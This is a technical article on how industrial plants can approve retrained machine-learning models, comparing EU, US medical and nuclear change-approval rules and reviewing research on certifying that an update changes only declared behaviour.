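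The best argument for these tools is that they can expose a fault before the conditions that trigger it occur. One simple method shuffles the recorded values of a single input, so that they no longer match the other readings, and measures how much the model's error grows. If shuffling the outdoor temperature barely affects the old estimator but doubles the new one's error, the new version has come to depend on the weather, perhaps because the refinery happened to run a heavier feed during a cold spell in the training period. Tests on records from that period would not reveal the problem, because the coincidence holds throughout them. An engineer who saw the dependence would expect poor estimates in the first cold week with a light feed.

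The same method can also mislead. Temperatures inside a column rise and fall together, so shuffling one of them creates combinations that never occur in practice, and the model's response to them may mean little. If two sensors carry nearly the same information, the tool may rate both as unimportant because the model can rely on either. A plausible explanation may reassure a reviewer who would otherwise have asked for another test. These tools are more useful for finding reasons to reject an update than for justifying its approval.

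The other option is a model simple enough to read. CISA and its co-authors advise owners to consider interpretable models where possible, and to check whether an established method would do before adopting a more complex one. Suppose a formula with six weights had an average error of 0.10 points at the column, against 0.08 for the current estimator. It would still meet the specification, and after each retraining an engineer could compare the six weights with the previous ones and calculate the effect of the change at any load. For many plants, that would justify the extra 0.02 points of error.

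## Rules that allow a change to be approved before it is made

The column's retraining job produces two new models a month. If engineers put every version through simulation, hardware-in-the-loop testing, four weeks of parallel running and a staged release, the next version would arrive before they finished with the last. A plant can instead review the retraining process once, in depth, and then check each new version only against limits the reviewers set in advance. Some laws already provide for this, though legislators mostly had manufacturers in mind rather than plants that retrain their own models.

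### What a pre-approved change is

A change is pre-approved when reviewers authorise its kind, limits and tests before anyone makes it. For the column, they would see the retraining scripts, the permitted data and the tests, but not the new parameters, which would not exist yet.

A pre-approved update differs from a replacement in kind, which skips review because it meets the existing specification. The update is expected to change the model's behaviour, and reviewers decide beforehand how much change to allow. In an emergency, such as a fault detector that stops raising alarms in the middle of the night, staff make the change on a quick approval and the full review follows.

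Advance approval is harder to distinguish from a standing permission to change anything. The refinery's retraining job had a standing permission at the start, because it could overwrite the live parameters and nobody had written down what would make a version unacceptable. A practical test is whether the job could produce a version that the approval does not cover. If it could not, the approval is a standing permission, whatever the document is called.

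IT departments have long pre-approved routine work such as installing a standard program on a laptop. They know how the laptop will be set up afterwards, but the refinery's staff know only how they will produce the next estimator.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's general law on AI, and its strictest duties apply to systems that it classes as high-risk. The provider of such a system, usually the company that develops it, must first carry out a conformity assessment, a documented check against requirements on matters such as risk management, data, accuracy and human oversight. *Article 43* of the Act, as reproduced by the European Commission, requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, even if the system stays with its current user.

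Schnurr (2026) explains in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that a modification is substantial if it was not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment and either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. A planned change is therefore not substantial, even if it affects accuracy.

Article 43 adds an exemption for systems that continue to learn after they go on sale or into service. It covers changes that the provider determined at the initial assessment and described in the technical documentation. That documentation must also explain the technical measures that keep the system compliant. *Recital 128*, in the Act's preamble, describes this kind of learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". A monthly job that requires an engineer's signature may not count as automatic. Its provider could rely on the general definition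 instead, which covers any planned change.

Schnurr treats routine retraining as a grey area. In one example, a company retrains a hiring tool on the latest twelve months of applications, and its performance shifts slightly between demographic groups. In another, staff lower the tool's cut-off score through the vendor's settings screen, which may change the risks even though the code and training data stay the same. An engineer who moves the column's alarm threshold makes a similar change.

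Providers also choose how broad a declaration to make. A broad declaration avoids later assessments, but the provider must first show that every version within it would comply. If the declaration is too narrow, ordinary updates fall outside it. A new assessment need not repeat tests on aspects that the modification leaves unaffected, according to the EU's general guide to product rules, which Schnurr cites. This helps much less with retraining than with replacing one part of a machine, because nobody knows which estimates are unaffected until someone has tested them.

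An update that stays within its declaration can also cause problems elsewhere. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one AI system rates the risk of surgery and a ward monitor from another vendor uses the rating to set its alert thresholds. A pre-declared update makes the ratings more accurate for elderly patients, but the monitor now receives ratings outside the range on which its maker validated it and may perform worse. The column would have the same problem if the fault detector used the butane estimate as an input. Ferrario and Hatherley similarly argue that a change that needs no new assessment can still alter how far users should rely on a system.

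For critical infrastructure, the provider carries out the assessment without an outside body, according to The Art of Service's guide to Article 43. A different company that makes a substantial modification becomes the provider of the modified system. A waterworks that retrained a vendor's high-risk model beyond the declared limits could therefore take on the vendor's duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, would then require the original vendor to provide documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give technical access for testing.

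### Which plants the AI Act reaches

The critical infrastructure category covers safety components in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, calls the category a "narrow gateway". Refineries and most factories are not on the list.

The July amendment also rewrote the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure endangers them. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of optimisation, automation or quality control do not qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

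In the draft examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, an AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network is in scope, but a tool that predicts maintenance for a gas pipeline is not, because the pipeline's safety systems operate independently of it. The electricity examples are harder to reconcile. Anomaly detection in grid data is in scope when it supports decisions about critical functions such as load distribution or shutdown, but out of scope when a human operator checks the anomalies and the system only adds information to the operator's decision. Many control rooms could fit either description. The Commission also excludes a system that forecasts grid imbalances because the link to harm is not direct, although it accepts that a bad forecast can affect the grid's stability. The amended definition does not require a direct link, so the final guidelines will have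 to explain that example better.

The column's estimator is probably outside the category on both counts, because it belongs to a refinery and is used to maintain product purity, while a separate safety instrumented system protects against high pressure. A model can also be high-risk under the Act as a safety component of a regulated product, such as pressure equipment. This would matter if the refinery ever put a model into a vessel's protective devices.

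The European Union postponed the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and the other listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for safety components of regulated products. A system already in service on the relevant date stays exempt until its design changes significantly. A new architecture would almost certainly count as a significant change, but nobody has settled whether new parameters in an unchanged architecture would. Systems intended for public authorities, which could include older models at a municipal waterworks, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

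### The EU Machinery Regulation

Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, which applies from 20 January 2027, covers machines such as presses, robots and packaging lines. A distillation column is probably not machinery under the regulation, but its pumps and compressors are.

The manufacturer has to establish the limits of a machine's safety functions in its risk assessment. After that, neither the operators nor the machine may alter settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. The Regulation has further requirements for control systems with "self-evolving behaviour":

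- The system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- It must record data on its safety-related decisions, which the Regulation requires to be kept for a year.
- People must be able to correct the machine at any time.

The machine's control system must log every version of safety software uploaded after sale and keep each record for five years after the upload. An auditor could use these records to find out which version was running, but the log need not include the thresholds around the model.

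A notified body, an independent organisation designated by a government, must assess a safety component that uses machine learning and has self-evolving behaviour. It is unclear whether this requirement covers a model that a manufacturer retrains in its own offices and installs in fixed form. The Regulation's definition of a substantial modification resembles the AI Act's. It covers physical or digital changes that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, and that create a new hazard or increase a risk and therefore require new protective measures.

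The July amendment took machinery out of most of the AI Act. The Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Article 43, which exempts pre-determined changes, is not on the European Union's list of AI Act provisions that the new requirements must reflect. A machine builder who wants to retrain a safety model under an advance plan will presumably have to rely on the words "foreseen or planned" in the Machinery Regulation's definition.

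### Two sets of rules from medicine

The most developed scheme for advance approval comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. The FDA released its final guidance on predetermined change control plans in December 2024, according to Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*. The current version is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A manufacturer submits the plan with its application to sell the device. Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* lists the plan's three parts: the planned modifications, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact.

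According to MedPath's *FDA Finalizes PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, changes consistent with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) need no new submission once the FDA has authorised the plan, but significant changes outside it do. The plan separates what may change from how the manufacturer will control the change, and industrial plants would benefit from doing the same. A refinery that listed only the permitted changes would have no set procedure for controlling them, and one that wrote only the procedure could retrain anything as long as it followed the steps. No outside regulator would review the refinery's plan before the first update, though the refinery could pay a consultant to do so.

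The EU's draft Annex 22, on AI in medicine factories, is much stricter. It is part of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice and was open for consultation from July to October 2025. IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026) describes the draft as covering only static models with deterministic outputs in critical applications. A static model does not learn during use, and a deterministic one always gives the same output for the same input. A factory could still train a new version, fix its parameters, and put it through change control and any necessary retests. Monthly retraining could therefore continue, but the draft offers no way to approve a year of updates in advance.

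The final document may not keep that position. According to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) is reassessing the draft's statement that adaptive and generative models should not be used in critical applications, and it scheduled a workshop on the annex for 30 June and 1 July. EMA (2026) reported in February that the draft had drawn about 1,300 comments and that the agency expected to publish the final document by the end of the year. IntuitionLabs was still treating the text as a consultation draft on 19 October 2026.

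Existing rules for medicine factories cover some model changes. Scilife, a software company, gives the example of a camera system that inspects vials. A routine supplier update replaces the detection model, but the screen looks the same. Scilife considers this a change that must be controlled under the current Annex 11, which deals with computerised systems.

### The American nuclear rule

A much older rule, 10 CFR 50.59, lets the owner of a nuclear power plant make certain changes without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission first. The owner compares each proposed change with the plant's safety analysis report, which describes the plant and the accidents it can withstand. The owner does not declare particular changes in advance.

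Under the version the Commission adopted in 1999, the owner needs a licence amendment if the change alters the technical specifications in the licence or meets any of eight criteria. Four criteria cover more than minimal increases in the frequency of accidents, the likelihood of equipment malfunctions, or the consequences of either. The others cover a new type of accident, a malfunction with a new result, an altered design limit for the barriers that contain radioactive material, and a departure from the approved methods of analysis. The owner keeps a written evaluation and reports its changes to the Commission at least every two years. A 2025 executive order required the Commission to revise its regulations broadly, so a plant should check the current wording.

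The rule depends on predicting the effect of a change correctly. At San Onofre in California, the owner installed new steam generators in 2010 and 2011, having concluded that most of the design changes needed no prior approval. A tube leaked in January 2012, inspectors found unexpected wear in many others, and the reactors never restarted. The manufacturer's computer code had greatly underestimated the speed of the steam. It is disputed whether a licence review would have found the error.

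For a learned component, the likelihood of a malfunction would be the difficult criterion to meet. A year of laboratory results without a failure supports only an upper bound of about 1 in 365 on the likelihood of failure, so an engineer can't easily show that retraining the model increases that likelihood no more than minimally. A model that only schedules maintenance on equipment outside the safety analysis would raise far fewer questions.

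### The rules compared

| Rule | What must be declared | Who approves | What voids the approval or exemption | Does it bind industrial plants? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Planned changes and the measures that keep the system compliant | The provider itself, for critical infrastructure | An unplanned change that affects compliance or the intended purpose | Yes, for safety components in listed infrastructure, from 2 December 2027 |
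| EU Machinery Regulation | Limits of the safety functions | The manufacturer, with a notified body for self-evolving safety components | An unplanned change that raises the risk and requires new protection | Yes, for machinery, from 20 January 2027 |
| 10 CFR 50.59 | No particular change; the safety analysis report sets the boundary | The plant's owner | Any of the eight criteria, or altered technical specifications | Yes, for US nuclear power plants |
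| FDA change control plan | Planned modifications, methods and impact | The FDA | A departure from the plan | No, borrowed from medicine |
| Draft Annex 22 | Nothing in advance; the tested model stays fixed | The medicine factory, subject to inspection | Any change reopens the question of retesting | Not yet, and only medicine factories; elsewhere, borrowed from medicine |

None of these rules clearly covers the column. The American process-safety rule does, and it requires the refinery to consider five matters before any change. The refinery could argue that one document addresses those matters for a series of updates, but an inspector might disagree.

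### A pre-approval for the column

A short version for the column's monthly retraining might read as follows.

| Clause | Text |
|---|---|
| Scope | Monthly retraining of the butane estimator and the fault detector |
| Permitted data | The latest three months of readings and laboratory results, from crude oils on the approved list. Every fifth laboratory result and all outside laboratory results stay out of training |
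| Fixed parts | Both architectures (for the estimator, 12 inputs and two layers of 64 units), preparation scripts, libraries, output limits of 0 to 3 per cent and the alarm threshold of 0.80 |
| Estimator tests | On held-back results from the past year, or since the last change to the column, an average error of at most 0.10 points overall and 0.12 at each load, with at least 20 results at each load. On three months of outside results, an average bias of at most 0.05 points in either direction |
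| Fault detector tests | Every fault in the reference set scores at least 0.80. Stored data from the past year produce no more than five false alarms a week |
| Limit on change | On the past year's readings, the estimator differs from the reference version by more than 0.20 points in at most 2 per cent of hours |
| Each version | A process engineer confirms the results and an operator installs the version |
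| Expiry | Twelve months after signature |
| Stop conditions | New trays or other work on the column; a new crude oil; a replaced sensor, or a recalibration that shifts an input by more than 1 °C; a fault in the laboratory analyser; two failed updates in a row; more than three estimates outside the output limits in a week |

After a stop, nobody installs another version until a full review reopens the approval. The current version can stay in service if it still passes the tests. Otherwise the fallback controller takes over, with its settings checked.

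The laboratory tests about 1,095 samples a year. Holding back every fifth sample gives 219 for checking, of which about 22 come from high load, just above the minimum of 20. The limit for each load is slightly looser than the overall limit because an average over 22 results varies more by chance than an average over 219. Version 7, the first after the tray change, would have failed before it went into service because there were too few high-load results.

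One month of faulty readings from the refinery's own analyser would cause a bias of 0.07 points. The outside results, about 27 in three months, would probably reveal it.

The reference version is the one reviewers approved when they signed the document. If the refinery compared each version only with its predecessor, every update could move the estimate by 0.20 points in the same direction and still pass. Twelve such updates would move it by 2.4 points, most of the estimator's range.

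The main question for reviewers is how broad the rule should be. Permitting any crude oil would let the refinery buy a new one without a review, but the tests on held-back data do not cover crudes the refinery has never processed. The approved list is therefore the better choice, even though purchasing staff may find it inconvenient.

### Whether a declaration is worth having

Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, raise an objection that applies to both the AI Act's exemption and the FDA's plans. Both presuppose evidence that an update changed behaviour only where its developer declared it would, and Usama and Qadir knew of no method that produced such evidence for language models. Suppose the refinery declares that an update will correct the estimates for one heavy crude. Even if the training job uses the permitted data, the architecture stays the same and the engineer signs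 off, the new version may give different estimates for light crudes, because training adjusts nearly all the parameters at once. In Usama and Qadir's experiments with language models, narrow updates often changed decisions well outside their declared scope.

A vague declaration makes this worse. Usama and Qadir point out that a declaration covering every possible input can never be broken and gives no information. A refinery with such a declaration might be less safe than one with none, because its engineers would stop reviewing updates they used to review.

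A specific declaration at least narrows what someone has to check. An auditor can confirm most of the column's fixed parts from hashes and the settings record, the training period from the job's log, and the expiry from the date. That leaves the clauses about behaviour. To check the limit on change, an engineer runs the new version and the reference version on the same stored readings and counts the hours in which they differ by more than 0.20 points. This needs no laboratory results and could take an afternoon. Without the declaration, the engineer would have to decide whether the new version was good enough in general, with no agreed point at which to stop checking.

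An update can be approved in advance only if someone can test the clauses of the declaration it depends on. A promise that retraining "will not reduce safety" is too vague to restrict updates, and a limit on errors at high load can't be tested if the records contain no high-load results. The stored readings may also omit conditions that the plant will meet next winter, so even a passed test supports the declaration only for conditions like those on record. Before signing, the reviewers could name the test and the data for each clause. If they can't do so for a clause, updates that depend on it should still go to full review.

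## Showing that an update changed only what was declared

The pre-approval for the column limits how often a new estimator may differ from the reference version over a year of stored readings. The limit counts every difference equally, which suits routine retraining but not a deliberate correction. Suppose the fault detector raises false alarms whenever the column runs one heavy crude, and the refinery retrains it to stop them. The update should change many decisions for that crude and very few for any other. Usama and Qadir propose a way to declare in advance the region where decisions should change, and then test whether the update stayed inside it.

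### Envelope, footprint and leakage

The method compares decisions. For the fault detector, a decision is whether the score reaches 0.80 and raises an alarm. Like the pre-approval's limit on change, the comparison needs no laboratory results. It also needs no list of real faults.

| Term | Meaning | Invented figures for the heavy-crude update |
|---|---|---|
| Declared change envelope | The inputs on which the update may change decisions | All minutes when the feed log lists the heavy crude |
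| Envelope mass (m) | The share of all inputs that lie inside the envelope | 15 per cent |
| Footprint | The inputs on which the old and new versions decide differently | 4.7 per cent of all minutes |
| Leakage | The share of decisions outside the envelope that change | 2 per cent |

The developer must write the envelope as a rule that a program can apply to any input, such as a category in the feed log or a score with a fixed cut-off. Usama and Qadir also allow a description in ordinary words, which a fixed language model applies.

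The developer publishes a hash of the rule before training starts. Otherwise, someone could train the new version, list the inputs on which it decides differently, and declare exactly those as the envelope. Leakage would then be zero for any update, however bad. The leakage limit should be in the same record. Usama and Qadir left it out of their hashes, so for one of their tests they had to divide the permitted error among four possible limits.

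### Why a limit on total change does not work

Every input lies either inside or outside the envelope, so the total share of changed decisions has two parts:

total change = m × (change inside) + (1 − m) × (leakage)

If the heavy-crude update changes 20 per cent of decisions inside the envelope and 2 per cent outside it, it changes 0.15 × 20 + 0.85 × 2 = 4.7 per cent of all decisions. Of that, 3.0 percentage points are the correction the refinery wanted.

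In one experiment, Usama and Qadir retrained a language model to file science and technology news under business. News questions made up 8.9 per cent of the queries, and the update changed the decision on 23.7 per cent of them, or 2.1 per cent of all queries. The update would therefore exceed a 2 per cent limit on total change even if it changed no decisions on other queries.

Loosening the limit to 5 per cent creates a different problem, because it allows less leakage from updates that make the intended change than from updates that don't. An update that made the change could leak up to (5 − 2.1) / 0.911 = 3.2 per cent and still pass, while one that failed to make it could leak up to 5 / 0.911 = 5.5 per cent.

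A limit on total change still makes sense for an update that should change nothing, such as a new software library. If two versions decide differently on less than 1 per cent of inputs, their error rates can't differ by more than one percentage point. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, used this to clear 56 per cent of harmless updates without any labels. When an update changed too much to be cleared this way, labelling only a sample of the disagreements took a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for labelling everything. The refinery could use this approach during parallel running by sending a physical sample to the laboratory when two versions of the estimator disagree. It couldn't do this with stored readings, because nobody can go back and take the sample.

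### A test that staff can watch

Suppose the refinery sets a leakage limit of 5 per cent and wants 95 per cent confidence. If the test's length is fixed in advance and no decisions change, the reasoning that gave 3/n requires the smallest n for which 0.95^n is at most 0.05. That n is 59, because 0.95^58 is about 0.051 and 0.95^59 is about 0.048.

People rarely keep to a fixed test, though. Suppose one decision changes within the first 59 cases, and the engineer continues to 93, the number at which a fixed test can allow one change. Either test alone would wrongly pass an update with 5 per cent leakage at most one time in twenty. Using the second when the first fails raises that to about 7.5 per cent, because the update gets two chances. Checking more often raises the error rate further. In a simulation with leakage exactly at a 2 per cent limit, Usama and Qadir recalculated a standard bound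 every five cases, stopped as soon as it passed, and wrongly certified 33 per cent of the updates.

Their continuous bound stays valid however often someone looks. It compares two explanations of the results so far. One is that leakage equals the limit, which gives a run of t unchanged decisions a probability of 0.95^t. The other averages over every possible leakage rate from 0 to 100 per cent, which gives the same run a probability of 1/(t + 1). The test passes when the second explanation does at least 20 times better than the first:

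1/(t + 1) ≥ 20 × 0.95^t

If leakage is at the limit, the chance that this ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the test runs. The ratio is 19.9 at t = 157 and 20.8 at t = 158, so establishing the bound takes 158 cases.

The extra 99 cases let the test continue after a changed decision and make its result hold for every limit at once. Continuous monitoring alone doesn't require them, because a test that fails an update at its first changed decision can be monitored throughout and still needs only 59 cases. With the continuous bound, one changed decision raises the number of cases needed from 158 to 210 instead of ending the test. Usama and Qadir also give a version for a single limit fixed beforehand, which needs at most 72 cases if no decisions change.

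For the fault detector, the difference appears after a change like the tray replacement, when stored readings no longer describe the column and the refinery has to run both versions side by side. The column supplies about 12 separate cases a day, roughly 10 of them outside the envelope. If no alarm decision changed, the fixed test would take about 6 days, the single-limit test about 7 and the continuous bound about 16.

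However, a limit of 5 per cent is far too loose for alarms. Suppose the approved version raises an alarm in 1 per cent of cases outside the envelope. A new version that never raised one there would leak only 1 per cent and pass. Usama and Qadir found a similar problem when they taught a model 400 false facts. One version leaked only 5.3 per cent overall but changed 89 per cent of its answers to a small group of closely related questions. They recommend declaring and certifying important groups separately. The refinery could apply the limit to cases that the approved version scored above 0.70. If it can collect only 64 such cases in a year, that is just enough for the fixed test but too few for the continuous bound.

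When groups are small, reviewers may also be tempted to accept an update because they found no significant harm. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated an update whose harm slightly exceeded the tolerance in one of 32 groups of 512 examples each. A rule that released the update unless it detected harm let it through in 99.7 per cent of trials. A rule that required evidence that any harm was within tolerance let it through in 2.6 per cent. But when they applied the stricter rule to real images of digits, they had too little data to certify any update and kept the old model every time.

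### How far narrow updates reach

Usama and Qadir measured leakage on language models from three families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They collected 34,136 multiple-choice and classification queries from eleven domains, including medicine, law, science and news, and counted a model's preferred answer letter as its decision. They reserved 30 per cent of the queries for use before and during training and audited the updates on the rest. They left half of the audit queries unused until a final check at the end.

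The main updates imitate requests a company might make: adapt a model to medical questions, to legal questions, or refile science news. Each used 2,000 training examples and LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Only about 7 to 36 per cent of the decisions these updates changed were within the declared scope.

On a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the medical update changed 9.9 per cent of decisions outside medicine, and 7.7 per cent of all decisions outside medicine switched between right and wrong. Accuracy figures would not have revealed this, because accuracy on those decisions rose by 1.1 points overall.

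In the training data for the news update, "business" was always option C, and the model partly learned to choose that letter. More than 80 per cent of the decisions that changed outside the news questions moved to C. Shuffling the order of the options during training reduced leakage on Qwen from 21.8 to 7.9 per cent.

Scores based on an update's stated scope, or on similarity to its training data, predicted which decisions would change about as well as chance. For the medical and legal updates, how close the old model had been to deciding the other way was a much better predictor. For example, if an alarm has a threshold of 0.80 and an update moves every fault score by less than 0.03, the alarm can change only where the old score was between 0.77 and 0.83. An engineer could count those cases before retraining to see how many alarm decisions even a small update could change.

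### Anchoring an update to the old model

The most effective remedy Usama and Qadir tested was anchoring. During training, the developer also runs the old and new models on unlabelled inputs and adds a penalty whenever the new model's answer probabilities move away from the old model's. In their main experiments, these inputs came from outside the envelope. The penalty targets the distance between the two models' probabilities, the quantity most closely related to leakage. Across 256 trained variants, this distance, measured outside the envelope, had a rank correlation of 0.94 with leakage.

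The table gives their results for the two main models at one penalty strength. For the medical and legal updates, the intended change is the gain in accuracy; for the news update, it is the additional share of science articles refiled.

| Model and update | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, anchored | Intended change, ordinary | Intended change, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, medical | 9.9% | 3.3% | +2.2 points | +2.2 points |
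| Qwen, legal | 9.5% | 2.2% | +8.1 points | +6.9 points |
| Qwen, news | 21.8% | 1.6% | +82.7 points | +84.3 points |
| Llama, medical | 15.9% | 5.2% | +1.3 points | +2.5 points |
| Llama, legal | 15.6% | 3.1% | +8.8 points | +11.7 points |
| Llama, news | 30.5% | 2.7% | +83.1 points | +83.9 points |

No ordinary LoRA update met a 5 per cent limit. All six anchored updates met it when each used its best strength, after 200 to 1,750 unlabelled queries. They met it again on the untouched queries after retraining from new random starting points. Anchoring also worked on the largest model, where it cut the medical update's leakage from about 7 per cent to under 3 per cent. On Mistral, the third model family, no variant reliably met the limit.

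The medical gains in the table are so small that chance could hide a loss. On a larger set of medical questions, the ordinary Qwen update gained 2.8 points and the anchored ones gained 1.5 to 2.2. Anchoring can also remove improvements outside the envelope, because the test counts every change there, good or bad, as leakage. If training on the heavy-crude data also improved the fault detector on light crudes, anchoring would tend to suppress that improvement, and the refinery would have to declare a wider envelope to keep it.

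The anchoring inputs need the same format as the inputs the developer wants to protect. Multiple-choice questions from other sources worked nearly as well as the original pool, while general chat text barely helped. For the fault detector, this would mean anchoring on stored readings from the column's own sensors.

Small changes outside the declared scope can add up over a series of updates. The guaranteed limit for a series is the sum of the individual limits, so twenty updates at 5 per cent each could in theory change every decision. In practice the total was much smaller. After four anchored updates, 4.3 per cent of Qwen's decisions outside all the declared scopes differed from the original model's, compared with 19.0 per cent after four ordinary updates. The column's pre-approval compares each version with one fixed reference, so the limits do not have to be added.

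### When a model disagrees with itself

A leakage test relies on a model giving the same decision each time for the same input. Large models often don't, even with deliberate randomness switched off. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces this to rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of the additions. A computer that kept three significant figures would round 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 would give 100 again. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 100.8, which rounds to 101. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order of the additions.

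Usama and Qadir reran the old model with different batches and found that between 0.4 and 1.2 per cent of its multiple-choice decisions changed, depending on the model. An update that changed nothing would therefore fail a leakage limit set below that level.

The differences grow with longer answers, because one changed word alters everything after it. The researchers gave the models 2,000 open-ended prompts and had another language model judge whether the content of their answers had changed. They didn't compare the judge's verdicts with people's. Rerunning the unchanged model changed the content of 21 per cent of Qwen's answers and 11 per cent of Llama's. No update met a limit of 5 or even 10 per cent, so the method does not work for open-ended text.

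That rules out certifying the full text of the refinery assistant's work orders. The refinery could still test a narrower output, such as which of five listed repairs the assistant puts first. The anchored updates changed only 1.6 to 3.4 per cent of the answers the models wrote out to multiple-choice questions.

Software that removes the numerical differences is improving. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the repeatable-output modes of two widely used serving programs. Some combinations matched every time, but another gave identical numbers in only 3 of 384 comparisons between reading a text in one pass and generating it word by word. Qin and colleagues also built a serving program with a formal proof of repeatability, and it matched in all 5,488 comparisons.

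Repeatability usually reduces speed. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a server's output fell by 56 per cent when one of eleven requests had to be repeatable, because all eleven then had to use the slower calculation. *CoRun* (2026) reports a technique for repeatability that produces 15 to 324 per cent more output than that kind of calculation.

The fault detector should be much easier to handle because it is small enough to process readings one minute at a time on a fixed processor. An engineer can run the approved version twice on the same stored readings. If the alarm decisions all match, numerical noise is unlikely to explain any leakage found later.

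### A region in which every model is acceptable

The envelope test applies to one finished update. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) instead look for a set of acceptable parameter values before anyone trains the update. This set, which they call a locally invariant domain, is a connected region around the current parameters in which every model meets a stated requirement, such as an accuracy of at least 90 per cent on the original task.

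In practice the region is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each parameter. The researchers compute it as follows:

1. Start with a box around the current parameters.
2. For each test case, carry the whole range of parameter values through the network, layer by layer, to get limits on the output.
3. Assume the worst output within those limits and check whether the requirement still holds on average.
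4. Enlarge the box step by step, trading its size against the requirement, and save versions along the way.
5. Check each saved box again and record the performance it guarantees.

After that, a developer can train with any method and on any data. If the new parameters fall outside the box, a program moves each out-of-range value to the nearest limit, which is called projection. The projected parameters meet the requirement without a new test.

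For example, the two-number estimator from the discussion of unreadable models calculates butane as 12.00 − 0.100 × temperature, which gives 1.0 per cent at 110 °C. Suppose the refinery requires every later version to stay within 0.10 percentage points of this formula's result between 105 and 115 °C. A box that lets the weight vary by up to 0.0004 and the constant by up to 0.05 meets the requirement, because the largest possible shift is 0.0004 × 115 + 0.05 = 0.096 percentage points.

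The two changes that cancelled out in that discussion, to a weight of 0.101 and a constant of 12.11, together move the estimate by at most 0.005 points anywhere in the range. But both values lie outside the box, so projection moves them back to 0.1004 and 12.05. A box limits each parameter separately, so it can't allow for changes that compensate for each other. In a network with thousands of interacting parameters, this excludes many good models.

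The calculated limits also get looser with every layer, so in deep networks the early layers end up almost frozen and most of the freedom to learn is in the last ones. For this reason, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues computed regions for every layer only in a small network that recognises handwritten digits, with two convolutional layers and one dense layer. For photographs they used a larger network, ResNet18, and updated only its final part. For hate speech and for the sentiment of reviews in several languages, they updated only a single layer that takes the fixed output of a commercial or open language model as its input. The guarantee covers that layer but not changes to the language model underneath.

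Where the method applied, it often performed about as well as established ways of preventing forgetting, and it also guaranteed a minimum level of performance. However, it could leave the model very little room to learn. In the hardest version of the digit test, a model held inside an ordinary region reached only 20 per cent accuracy on the second pair of digits. When the researchers used examples from the second task to choose which parameters to leave free, and froze the other 82.5 per cent, accuracy rose to 73 per cent on average, with wide variation between runs. A plant could do something similar only if some data from the new conditions were already available.

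The calculation itself is quick. Training on two digit tasks took 43 seconds, including 13 for the region, against 16 seconds for ordinary training.

The guarantee also has to allow for the number of test results, N. If the requirement concerns a share of cases, the worst model in the box has to beat the limit by √(ln 20 / 2N) at 95 per cent confidence. With the column's 219 held-back laboratory results, that margin is about 8 percentage points. If the refinery wants no more than 10 per cent of estimates to be wrong by more than 0.20 points, the calculated worst case can include at most 3 such estimates among the 219.

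### The two methods side by side

| | Change envelope | Locally invariant domain |
|---|---|---|
| What the method guarantees | Few decisions outside the envelope differ from the old model's | Average performance stays above a set level |
| Inputs | Like the audit sample, outside the envelope | Like the test data for the original task |
| Updates covered | One finished update | Any update that stays in the region or returns to it by projection |
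| Labels | None | Needed when the requirement is accuracy |
| Largest models tested | 72 billion parameters with LoRA; 8 billion with every weight retrained | A small digit network in full; only final layers elsewhere |

Neither group tested its method on plant data. The experiments used exam questions, news, chat, photographs and online comments, so there is no evidence yet of how much a retrained soft sensor leaks or how large a useful region around one would be.

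The two guarantees also differ more than they seem to. Qwen's medical update would have met a requirement on average accuracy outside medicine, since accuracy there rose, yet it changed nearly a tenth of the decisions. An update with no leakage, on the other hand, keeps every mistake the old model made outside the envelope.

A plant could combine them. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used accuracy as their requirement, but their definition allows others. The refinery could treat the approved fault detector's decisions outside the envelope as the correct answers and compute a region in which every version agrees with at least 95 per cent of them. The column's estimator has only 5,057 parameters, so computing a region for the whole network is also plausible. The envelope test needs decisions rather than estimates, but the refinery could count an estimate as changed when it moves by more than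 0.20 points, as the pre-approval already does.

### The assumption of independent samples

Both guarantees assume that the test cases are independent draws from the conditions the model will meet. Consecutive minutes at the column are not independent, and treating them as if they were can cause a large error. Suppose a new fault detector changes every decision in one out of five two-hour periods and none in the others, so its leakage is 20 per cent. An engineer who treats each minute as a separate case needs 158 unchanged cases to pass the update with the continuous bound, which is 2 hours and 38 minutes of readings. Those readings span only two or three periods, so the update has about a 60 per cent chance of passing, when the guaranteed maximum is 5 per cent.

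Picking minutes at random from a stored year mostly solves this, but only for statements about that year. Usama and Qadir did much the same when they audited a fixed pool of queries in random order, and their simulations confirmed that the bound held for the pool. Sampling is unnecessary for a model as small as the fault detector, because an engineer can run both versions on all 525,600 minutes of the year and count the changed alarms outside the envelope. That count has no statistical error, but next year may not resemble the stored one.

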